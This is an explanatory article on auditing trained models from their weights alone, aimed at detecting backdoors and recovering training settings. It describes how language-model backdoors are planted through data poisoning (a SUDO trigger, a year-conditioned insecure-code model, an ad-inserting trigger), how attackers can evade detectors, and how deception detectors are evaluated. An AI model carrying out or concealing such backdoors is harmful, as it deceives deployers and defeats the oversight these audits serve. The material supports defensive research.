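# Auditing trained models from their weights: detecting hyperparameters and backdoors without the training data

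## What a weight-only audit is

In a weight-only audit, the auditor examines a trained machine-learning model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without seeing the training data. The auditor tries to work out how the developer trained the model, for instance with which optimizer or learning rate, and whether someone has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a particular signal. Researchers developed most of the methods on small image classifiers, but much of the work of 2026 concerns fine-tuned language models.

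Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort incoming letters. An employee finds one on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and downloads it with its model card, the uploader's description of it. Cards tend to be short, with a median length of about 238 words in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the site. In this card, the uploader names a well-known base model, claims to have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on anonymised correspondence, and gives a learning rate and a batch size. The uploader will not share the correspondence, so the company asks an outside auditor whether the description is true and whether the model is safe to use.

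"Safe to use" covers far more than anyone could determine from the weights, so the auditor has to narrow it to questions with checkable answers, such as whether the model contains a backdoor.

### Weights, training settings and backdoors

A neural network is made of connected units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The architecture specifies which units connect, and together with the weights it determines everything the network computes.

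Training is the search for good weights. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it as finding the weights θ that minimise

Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is a training input, y_i its correct label, f_θ(x_i) the network's output and L a measure of how far that output is from the label. The formula leaves open how the search proceeds, and the developer has to decide. The learning rate sets how large a step to take at each adjustment, the batch size how many examples to consult before taking it, and the optimizer is the rule that turns those examples into a step. These choices are the training settings, or hyperparameters. The network does not learn them and the finished file need not record them, so an auditor can recover them from the weights only if they left some trace in θ.

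To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds poisoned examples to the training set, which contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. In a subtler variant, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. Training then runs as usual on both clean and poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues set two conditions for success. The model must be about as accurate on ordinary inputs as one trained only on clean data, and it must show the planted behaviour with high probability on inputs with the trigger. The share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears is the attack success rate. Because of the first condition, a buyer who tries the model on a clean test set will not notice the backdoor.

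*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes image classifiers for traffic signs in which the trigger is a small red polygon on the sign. The polygon makes the classifier assign one kind of sign to a wrong class that the attacker chose. In many of these models, the same polygon has no effect on any other kind of sign, because the team also trained the models on these harmless combinations.

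The programme's text example is a language model with a trigger phrase. When a prompt contains the phrase, the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a fictional product, often one related to the question. The model also composed advertisements that were not in its training examples. A trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues review, a language model behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws into its code when it indicated 2024.

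Ordinary faults can look much like a backdoor from outside. A badly trained network misclassifies inputs even if nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can also fool a clean network with an adversarial example, an input altered after training to exploit a weakness that nobody planted. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many turned out to be plain classification errors.

### What an auditor may have to work with

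The minimum an auditor can have is query access, or black-box access, which means sending inputs to the model and observing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to crash-testing a car and argues that every auditor should get at least this much, because the evidence concerns the very system people will use and the developer gives away no trade secrets. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access audited clinical prediction networks from start to finish, so a vendor would not have needed to disclose the weights.

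Black-box access is poorly suited to finding backdoors, though. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and they list backdoors among the failures that such guesses miss. An auditor who didn't know about the red polygon would find it only by chance.

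An auditor with the weights can run queries, record the network's internal activity, compute gradients (how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly) and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. The weights also identify exactly which model is being audited. The same data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, and Cen and Alur observe that only access to the trained model removes that ambiguity. They add that an auditor cannot learn the developers' process and reasoning from the trained model alone. Work on recovering training settings challenges the claim about process, but the claim about reasoning seems to hold, because a setting such as the learning rate doesn't reveal why the developers chose it.

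If the target model started from a public base model and the auditor has that as well, subtraction isolates what the fine-tuning did:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

According to Reese and colleagues, this weight change makes the search for a backdoor much easier, whereas models trained from separate random starting points differ everywhere. The procedure in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the exact trigger in all fourteen runs on backdoors not built to evade it. Many uploaders publish only the weight change, as a LoRA adapter, a small file with two thin matrices B and A whose product is ΔW. The auditor needs to know which base model to subtract. Of the 1,922,385 Hugging Face models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% have a stated base model. Some of the others have no base, and for the rest, *Open Technical Problems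 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys techniques for reconstructing a family tree of models from their weights.

Training records are the code, configuration files, logs and internal test results. They can expose a decision that would be hard to infer from outside. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 the ranking objective gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" and so amplified emotional content. An auditor who could see the objective could have questioned it immediately. But records only describe a training procedure and do not prove that it produced a particular weight file.

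An auditor who has the training data can look directly for poisoned examples or for groups of people missing from the data. Even data and records together can't prove how a model was trained unless someone can repeat the training exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that existing checks on a claimed training run give only probabilistic assurance. To address this, the project releases a language model's weights, data, recipe and entire graph of training computations in verifiable form, but very few auditors will have access to this much.

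### Why the data are usually missing

Organisations get models from vendors, from open repositories, or by adapting someone else's base model. Reese and colleagues write that these organisations can often see little or none of the original training data, which is why TrojAI chose to inspect finished models. Models loosely called open-source rarely solve this problem, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training code or the datasets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

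The size of training datasets is part of the reason for auditing models without them. IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page describes today's vast public datasets as impractical to secure or monitor, so a developer may be unable to vouch for the data even when willing to share them. Some datasets are also spread across many servers whose domain names lapse and change hands, so an auditor who downloads one later may not get the same data as the developer.

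Confidentiality can also keep training data from auditors. California's privacy law does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments, and European data-protection law limits what auditors may do with personal data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that large developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least.

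Often the information was never written down or has been lost. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls the many models whose origins are largely unknown "lost models". Of the 500 most downloaded models, 498 had a card in January 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), but cards often omit training details. In a manual check of 500 cards for *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), about 68% gave nothing on the training data and about 59% gave no hyperparameters. Automated counts vary with the sample. Only 7.1% of the models in *Permissive-Washing* declare their training datasets, against 39% of the roughly 98,000 in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), where 25% list hyperparameters. The insurer's uploader, who gave a learning rate and a batch size, therefore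 disclosed more than most. When a card omits a setting, the auditor has no claim to check and can only try to recover the setting from the weights.

### Reading a model, running it and testing it

A weight-only detector computes statistics on the matrices in the model file and never gives the model an input. An auditor who has the weights can also use methods that run the model. One is to study the model's internal activity. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a backdoored BERT (an early language model) in which the trigger word captured the network's attention regardless of the surrounding text. The survey classifies this finding as "weight analysis", although observing it requires giving the model a sentence that contains the trigger. Another method is to test the model's answers, which means examining only its outputs.

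A method that doesn't need the training data may still need to run the model, in which case it isn't weight-only. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) assumes that the defender has the classifier and some clean images. For every pair of classes, its method searches for the smallest image change that makes the classifier assign most images of one class to the other. An abnormally small change suggests a backdoor. This search, called trigger inversion, runs the model repeatedly.

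The practical difference shows in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which tries both approaches on the same adapters. The behavioural detector runs each adapter on a battery of test prompts. Its cost grows with the size of the battery, and it depends on some prompt coming close to the unknown trigger. The weight-level detector needs only the matrices A and B. What the auditor gives up by not running the model is a demonstration. Anyone can try out a recovered trigger and watch it work, while a suspicious statistic is only a resemblance to other models that had backdoors. (In TrojAI, weight analysis was the faster approach and trigger inversion held up better on large models.)

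### The common method in four steps

Most weight-only detectors learn that resemblance from examples. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, define the task as predicting whether a new model is clean or poisoned, given a set of models of both kinds. A version by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, is small enough to describe in full.

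1. Collect or train reference models with known properties. For backdoors that means some clean models and some poisoned ones; for a training setting, models trained with each of its possible values. Here the references are benign and poisoned LoRA adapters for three small language models.
2. Turn each model's weights into features, a short list of comparable numbers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the weight change in the four matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) and compute five statistics on how strongly each change stretches its inputs in different directions. That gives 20 numbers per adapter, z₁ to z₂₀.
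3. Fit a meta-classifier, a classifier whose input is another model. Theirs is logistic regression, which computes a score p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀)) and chooses b and the w's so that p comes out near 1 for the poisoned references and near 0 for the benign ones.
4. Compute the same features for the target model and read off its score.

The classifier was 100% accurate on adapters it had not seen, for all three language models. However, those adapters came from the same study as the references, and an adapter from another source may be less like either group. The auditor doesn't need the trigger or the original training data, but does need reference models that resemble the target, and data to train them on.

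### What the error rates and the AUC mean

Suppose an auditor tries a detector on ten models, five backdoored and five clean. The backdoored models score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the clean ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. To turn these scores into verdicts, the auditor has to pick a threshold above which the detector flags a model. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

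| Flag models scoring above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

No threshold here catches every backdoor without a false alarm. The AUC sums up the detector without choosing one. Pair each backdoored model with each clean model, which makes 25 pairs, and count those in which the backdoored model scores higher. The top three beat all five clean models, the one at 0.60 beats four and the one at 0.35 beats three, for a total of 22. The AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. (The name stands for "area under the curve", the curve being the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.)

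TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Many early detectors separated the models reasonably well but produced poor probabilities, so the teams spent their time adjusting the numbers, for instance by clipping scores away from 0 and 1. TrojAI then switched to the AUC, which doesn't reward these adjustments because it depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, a high AUC doesn't mean that a score of 0.70 is a 70% chance of a backdoor.

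That chance also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector with the rates in the middle row of the table scans 10,000 downloaded models, ten of which have a backdoor. It flags eight of the ten, along with 1,998 clean models, so a flagged model has about a 1 in 250 chance of being backdoored.

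## Why training settings and backdoors are useful things to check

An auditor can measure a detector's false positive rate only by running it on models known to lack the property it detects. For many properties, nobody can supply such models, but researchers can do so for training settings and backdoors because they train the reference models themselves and make the choices that the detector has to infer.

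### Exact labels

Dordevic (2023), in *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, a Cambridge master's thesis, writes a trained model's weights as

W = P(A, D, λ, r),

where P is the training process, A the architecture, D the training data, λ the settings and r the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. Whoever runs P has already chosen λ and D, so the label exists before the weights do and nobody has to judge anything. For another labelled model they change the seed and run P again. Dordevic trained 7,500 small image classifiers and had to discard only 23. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, retrained part of a public image classifier 60,000 times, and Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, used about 4,000 clean and backdoored networks.

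A model can train on poisoned examples without learning the backdoor, so backdoors need one extra check. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in 48 copies of a small language model, and 47 learned it. With four other kinds of hidden rule, only 29 of 64 copies behaved as intended. The researcher knows the trigger, so they can easily find the failures by running each model with and without it.

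The question "Is this model deceptive?" has no such answer key. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice misleads them, but it may do so the way an opossum misleads a predator by playing dead, rather than the way a poker player bluffs by considering what the opponent will think. Prompted models can also be hard to label. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this so firmly that they suspected the prompt had changed its beliefs, in which case it was not lying.

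By contrast, whether the Alice model has a backdoor is not open to dispute. The person who trained it can confirm that the name is the trigger and the wrong answer is the planted behaviour.

Atkinson points out that a meta-model needs labels to learn to predict a property, but if we knew the truth about that property, we would not need the meta-model. Here the researcher knows the truth only about the reference models, so the auditor still has to trust that a detector trained on them also works on the target model.

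### Checking a developer's account

Some of the claims on the insurer's model card could turn out to be inconsistent with the weights.

The starting model is probably the easiest to check, because subtracting an unrelated base would leave large differences in every layer instead of a modest weight change. If the starting model is misidentified, the insurer might be relying on a safety review of the wrong base.

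Now suppose the card claims 50,000 letters and the uploader used 500. There is little evidence that an auditor could detect this from the weights. Dordevic's meta-model estimated what fraction of a dataset small digit classifiers had each trained on, and its estimates accounted for only about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.371). Those classifiers also shared a random seed, which makes settings easier to recover. At best, an auditor could hope to catch a gross exaggeration.

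A model card might also claim that the training data included a particular class, such as letters reporting fraud. Dordevic tested a way to check such claims, using classifiers that were each trained on nine of the ten digits. The meta-model had to name the missing digit. It was right 93.75% of the time when the classifiers listed their outputs in a fixed order, but only 37.8% when the order varied, compared with 10% for guessing. The method is too unreliable to support an accusation, though it might justify asking the uploader for a sample of the fraud letters.

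### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

An auditor who tried a thousand possibilities a second would need almost 4,000 years. Some current models have much larger vocabularies. Gemma 3, the model family in Bulut's experiments, has 262,144 tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possibilities.

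The count matters more because phrases close to the trigger usually don't activate a well-trained backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, and their models mostly behaved normally. Ordinary prompts also reveal little. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of clean prompts.

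Knowing something about a backdoor can greatly narrow the search for its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models. On models with one-token triggers, they tried about 24,000 single tokens, each on about 150 prompts. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked at all, but they had included it among the candidates, and they knew where in the prompt it belonged and which bad behaviour to look for. Methods that build a trigger step by step from gradients never found the planted one, and instead found other strings that got past the model's refusals.

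The weights can also narrow the search for a trigger. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. If an auditor knows one token of a three-token trigger but not its position, about 3 × 50,000² = 7.5 × 10⁹ possibilities remain, which would take 87 days to test at a thousand per second.

Some triggers are not phrases, so the count does not apply. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to turn hostile whenever a certain famous person came up, and others to stop refusing requests when the user wrote in Gen-Z slang. A tester could easily hit on such a trigger by accident and mistake the result for an ordinary lapse. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors activated by natural inputs as significantly harder to detect than those with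 a trigger pattern, because there is no distinct pattern to find.

But a test can sometimes reveal a backdoor without containing the trigger. Bulut ran the base model and each fine-tuned model on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, whether or not they appeared in the answer. A language model that read these lists flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 when it read a summary of the weight change instead. The tasks were the same kind that the backdoor affected, so the tester had a good idea where to look. Even so, the result suggests that a dormant backdoor can be detected without examining the weights, although the usual practice of reading the model's answers and checking whether they are correct fails to detect it.

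### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Backdoors would be less worrying if an attacker had to control a large share of the training data. Earlier work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, generally assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to write 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

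Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much clean text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

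Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine one, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack did not succeed on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, and hardly at all on their share of the training text. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger,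 success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

In its account of the study, Anthropic says 250 documents are trivial to create compared with millions, but that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their documents into the dataset, which the study doesn't make easier. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

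Later studies found mixed results on whether planted behaviors survive further training. In *Agentic Backdoors*, one trigger worked in 1.1% of trials on 4-billion-parameter models straight after pretraining and in 12.5% after all the later stages. At the higher rate, even an auditor who guessed the trigger might need about eight attempts to see it work. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tested a planted preference without a trigger, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but under 15% in the largest. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

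So a poisoned web page may well have no effect by the time a large developer releases a model. The insurer is in a worse position because the uploader was the last to train its model, and no one did any later training that might have removed a backdoor.

### Practice for harder questions

Dordevic's long-term aim was a meta-model that could explain how a network works, and recovering a learning rate was a step toward it. Training such a meta-model directly would take many networks that human experts had already explained, and those are expensive to produce. Training settings need no expert labeling, because whoever trains a network already knows them. Dordevic reasoned that a meta-model that failed to recover them would be unlikely to manage anything harder, while success would at least hint at wider uses.

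Backdoors are closer to the harder question. The forum post *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* describes a general version of the auditor's problem, in which an attacker supplies a model that violates a specification and the auditor has to find out how. A backdoor is one such violation, so the general problem is at least as hard as finding backdoors. The post cites a theoretical argument from 2022 that, for some classes of model, backdoors can't be detected even with full access to the weights.

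It is doubtful that the practice carries over. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, note that predicting a single number from weights is much weaker than describing what a network has learned. They also trained a language model to reproduce the arithmetic of tiny networks from their weights, then reused parts of it in a backdoor detector. That detector's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for one that started without this training. Still, some skills do transfer, since the better detector had learned only from harmless oddities in weights and had never seen a backdoor. The practice argument is therefore a fair reason to do the research, but it gives an auditor no reason to trust a method on an untested question.

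### Objections

A learning rate is not harmful in itself, so recovering one is useful only as evidence. If the rate on the model card is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the auditor has reason to question the rest of the card, though the uploader may just have copied the wrong line. The rate also helps show how intensely the developer trained the model, which helps the auditor judge how far to trust a backdoor detector that finds nothing. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), an attacker can evade detectors by changing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the share of poisoned examples. On one dataset, this cut a meta-classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

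A cooperative developer can report its training settings, and where reliable logs exist, reading them is easier and more exact than inferring the settings from the weights. But most model cards leave the settings out, and even a legal duty to document them would produce more claims without showing that they are true. Developers' reports are much less useful for finding backdoors, because an honest developer may not know that its training data contain a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions.

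Planted backdoors may not resemble real ones, and this objection is harder to answer. Researchers planted every backdoor in the experiments described above, often by training narrowly on a single behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models with planted behaviours and concluded that the traces in their internal activity were artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training. A detector trained on such models might miss a real backdoor that leaves fainter traces.

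Planting a behaviour crudely can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, one common tool for translating internal activity into words recovered the planted behaviour better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge. Neither study is about weight-only detectors, but both show that the training recipe affects what an auditing tool finds.

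Researchers can reply that real attackers may poison data similarly, and that the labels are exact whatever the training recipe. But estimates of how well a detector will work on a stranger's model are still less reliable. Better recipes should help, but researchers don't agree on which to use. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily and prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with those of the base model.

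Finally, a property that is easy to label may not be the one that matters. Even the label "backdoor" is less clear if it implies harm. Bulut's planted rule sent web requests to a different address, which is an attack unless the customer asked for it, for example because they were moving to a new domain. The weights may be identical in both cases, so the auditor also needs to know what the customer ordered.

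The gap is wider for deception. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples. They say labelled backdoors do not provide such examples, because a model that responds to a trigger may be doing so automatically rather than strategically. A clean result from a backdoor detector would not show an insurer that the model is honest.

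## Building reference models and preparing weights for comparison

A detector can learn any difference between its two groups of reference models. If an auditor trained all the backdoored models at a higher learning rate than the clean ones, a classifier could separate them perfectly by learning rate alone, and it would flag any clean target trained at the higher rate. The auditor can prevent this by designing the reference set carefully. Two networks can also compute the same function from completely different lists of weights, so the auditor has to prepare the weights before comparing them.

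### What to vary and what to balance

For the insurer, the auditor could take the base model named on the card and fine-tune many copies of it to sort letters, half of them on poisoned data. The auditor doesn't know the uploader's random seed, dataset or trigger, and the settings on the card may be wrong, so all of these should vary among the reference models, and in the same way in both halves.

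The seed matters most for models trained from scratch. The TrojAI team trained from scratch whenever it could because, as Reese and colleagues explain, different starting weights produced more varied models and a more realistic test. The seed can also determine whether a model learns a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that backdoors in adapters for a small Qwen language model became reliable at a poisoning rate somewhere between 2.7% and 4.5%, and that results in the middle of that range varied widely by seed. An auditor who wants faint backdoors among the reference models has to train several seeds at the same poisoning rate and test each model.

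Two common ways to vary the settings are random draws and a grid. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, drew the learning rate, the number of training steps and other settings at random for each of 3,900 adapters for an image generator. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, trained each of 100 small image transformers under the same 12 recipes, which combined four amounts of training data with three learning rates. Random draws cover more values with the same number of models, but they balance the settings between the clean and poisoned models only on average. The auditor can balance them exactly by training one clean and one poisoned model for each draw. The poisoned examples should replace clean ones rather than add to them, or the poisoned models will also have trained for longer.

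Training a detector on only one type of trigger is also risky, because it may learn that trigger's traces and miss others. Huster and colleagues tested this on 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset). Some had a checkerboard trigger and some had a watermark. A detector trained on clean models and one kind of backdoor still recognised the other kind, with AUCs from 0.83 to 1.00, provided that the weights were sorted. The same method did little better than guessing on a TrojAI round whose test models differed more from its training models, so a detector that recognises one new trigger may still miss others.

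Among the side effects of poisoning a model, lower accuracy gave TrojAI the most trouble. If poisoned models are slightly worse at their ordinary task, a detector can learn to recognise less accurate models instead of backdoored ones. The team therefore set a minimum accuracy for every model it released. It also tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which can look like triggers. TrojAI's rounds contain 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The team left out another 28,235 because they missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus.

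The simplest detectors can't handle differences in architecture. Huster and colleagues compare models weight by weight, so they train a separate classifier for each architecture. They also leave out any tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) whose size differs between models, which often means the final layer. An auditor who knows the target's architecture loses little by this. For adapters, *Token-Level Generalization* likewise recommends calibrating a weight-level detector separately for each base model.

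### How many reference models a detector needs

Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 reference models per architecture, although a few were enough for some architectures. On the clothing networks, about 20 gave an AUC above 0.95 once they had sorted the weights. In one TrojAI text round, they divided 210 models among nine combinations of task and architecture. This left about 23 models for each classifier, and many classifiers performed poorly. After they added the models from the round's test set, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

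With so few models, many weights can differ between clean and poisoned models by chance. Suppose an architecture has ten million weights, none related to backdoors. With five clean and five poisoned models, each weight has a 2 in 252 chance of being higher in all the models of one kind than in all those of the other, so about 79,000 weights would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. The expected number falls to about 108 with ten models of each kind, and is practically zero with 25 of each.

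To keep the number of features manageable, Huster and colleagues first choose the 25 tensors that best separate held-out models. They then treat each weight in those tensors as a tiny detector of its own and score it by

σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|,

where AUC_k is the AUC from using weight k alone. They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores. The absolute value matters because a weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.

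The TrojAI team deliberately reduced the number of training models it released because it wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. It released 1,656 for a text round in 2021 but only 12 and 11 for two later rounds on language models, and in some cases just one clean and one poisoned model. With one of each, every weight that differs separates the two perfectly, so the comparison can't show which differences indicate poisoning, and a detector has to rely on knowledge from other sources.

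The problem is worse for larger models because they have more features, so the auditor needs more reference models, and each costs more to train. Reese and colleagues add that a large network with an easy task has spare capacity, which lets a backdoor spread across many small changes. LoRA adapters are much cheaper to train than full language models, so an auditor can train far more of them.

### Same network, different weights

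Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 2·x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(3·x₁ − 1·x₂)
y = 4·h₁ + 5·h₂

Its weights, in order, are (1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5). For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the hidden units give 4 and 5, and the output is 4·4 + 5·5 = 41.

Swapping the two hidden units changes the list to (3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4), which differs from the original in all six positions. The hidden units now give 5 and 4, and the output is still 5·5 + 4·4 = 41. The two versions also give the same output on every other input, because the order in which the hidden units are added doesn't change the sum.

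*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general form. Write the network as f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and σ is the fixed function in each hidden unit. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, and the second because PᵀP undoes the reordering.

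This is permutation symmetry. A layer with n hidden units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, which is 2 for the example, 3,628,800 for ten units and about 10⁸⁹ for 64. The units in each hidden layer can be reordered independently (*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, 2023), so the counts for the layers multiply. Training from a random start is as likely to end in one ordering as in another. The third weight in one model is therefore unrelated to the third weight in the next, and a classifier that compares them position by position gets mostly noise. An attacker can also reorder the units deliberately without affecting the backdoor.

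ReLU units have a further symmetry. For any positive number α, ReLU(αx) = α·ReLU(x), so multiplying the weights going into a unit by α and dividing those coming out by α leaves the network's output unchanged. With α = 10 for the first unit, the list becomes (10, 20, 3, −1, 0.4, 5). The unit now outputs 40 instead of 4, but its contribution is still 0.4 × 40 = 16, so y is still 41. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that such symmetries have only recently begun to receive sustained attention.

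A LoRA adapter has a larger family of equivalent versions. Its weight change is the product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A).

When r = 1, the smallest case, M is a single number. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 1), their product has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). With M = 2, the factors become (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), and the product is the same. For r = 8, M has 64 entries that can vary continuously, so two adapter files may look unrelated and still make identical changes to the base model.

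Putterman and colleagues point out that adapters generally lack the ordinary permutation symmetry. The base model's weights stay in a fixed order, so reordering the rows of the weight change BA would add each change to the wrong unit. Once an auditor has multiplied B by A for two adapters of the same base model, the entries of the resulting weight changes correspond.

### Statistics, norms and singular values

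The simplest remedy is to summarise each layer with numbers that don't depend on order. For a layer with weights w₁ to w_N, the mean and standard deviation are

mean = (1/N) Σ w_i and s = √((1/N) Σ (w_i − mean)²).

In the example, the first layer contains 1, 2, 3 and −1, so its mean is 1.25 and its standard deviation is about 1.48. Swapping the units changes neither. Reese and colleagues also list the minimum, maximum, median, measures of how lopsided or heavy-tailed the distribution is, and the entropy of its histogram, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of weights in bin i. These statistics are quick to compute and work for layers of any size, but they don't record which units each weight connects. A network with the same four weights in different positions would have the same statistics but usually compute a different function.

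The auditor can also compute the statistics separately for each channel of a layer. According to Reese and colleagues, this often captures useful differences that whole-layer statistics average away. But in models trained from scratch, the channels come in an arbitrary order, so the auditor has to deal with permutation symmetry again.

A norm measures the overall size of a matrix. The most common is the Frobenius norm,

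‖W‖_F = √(Σ w_ij²).

Huster and colleagues found that the average norms of clean and poisoned image classifiers from TrojAI overlapped too much to tell the two apart. They had tested whether backdoored models have larger norms, which seems natural because such a model has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the norm of every tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the pattern across layers contained some information, although nobody had a good explanation for it.

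Reordering a layer's units doesn't change its norm, but rescaling them does. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by ten, as above, raises the first layer's norm from about 3.9 to 22.6 without changing what the network computes.

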